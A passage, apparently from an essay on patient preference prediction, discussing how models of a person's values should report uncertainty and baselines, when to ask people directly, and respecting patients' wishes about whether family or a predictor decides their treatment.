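Based on 60 choices between kidney patients, we estimate a 50% to 73% chance that Hanna would give the ventilator to the parent. The estimate is 50% if the order of arrival doesn't matter to her, and 73% if it matters as much as five years on the kidney list. We have not tested whether her priorities for kidneys apply to ventilators. She has not judged any case in which doctors take a ventilator away from a patient.

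The report should also state how often Hanna gives the same answer when asked again, and how accurately a simple rule applied to everyone would predict her answers. Without those two figures, readers can't tell whether 70% accuracy is close to the best possible or no better than a prediction that ignores her choices.

If the person can still answer, the first step is usually to ask them. This is most important when the stakes are high, the options are close, or the new case contains something the person has never considered. People should answer before they see the model's prediction, so that they don't simply adopt it. It may also help to ask again a few days later and in a different form, since both time and wording affect people's answers.

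Predictions can make it easier to ask people about their values. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that a P4 could draft a patient's advance instructions while the patient is still able to correct them. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiment, people's corrections to a model's inferences made its predictions more accurate. A correction such as "I chose her because of her children, not because she had waited longer" would also help us predict that person's choice between someone with children and someone who has waited longer.

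When patients can no longer be asked about treatment, their earlier answers about who should decide may help. Some patients want the decision to follow the most accurate prediction of their wishes, while others would rather have their family decide, even if the family is more likely to get those wishes wrong. A hospital that follows only the most accurate predictor could give the second group the treatment they would have chosen but still violate their wish to have their family decide.
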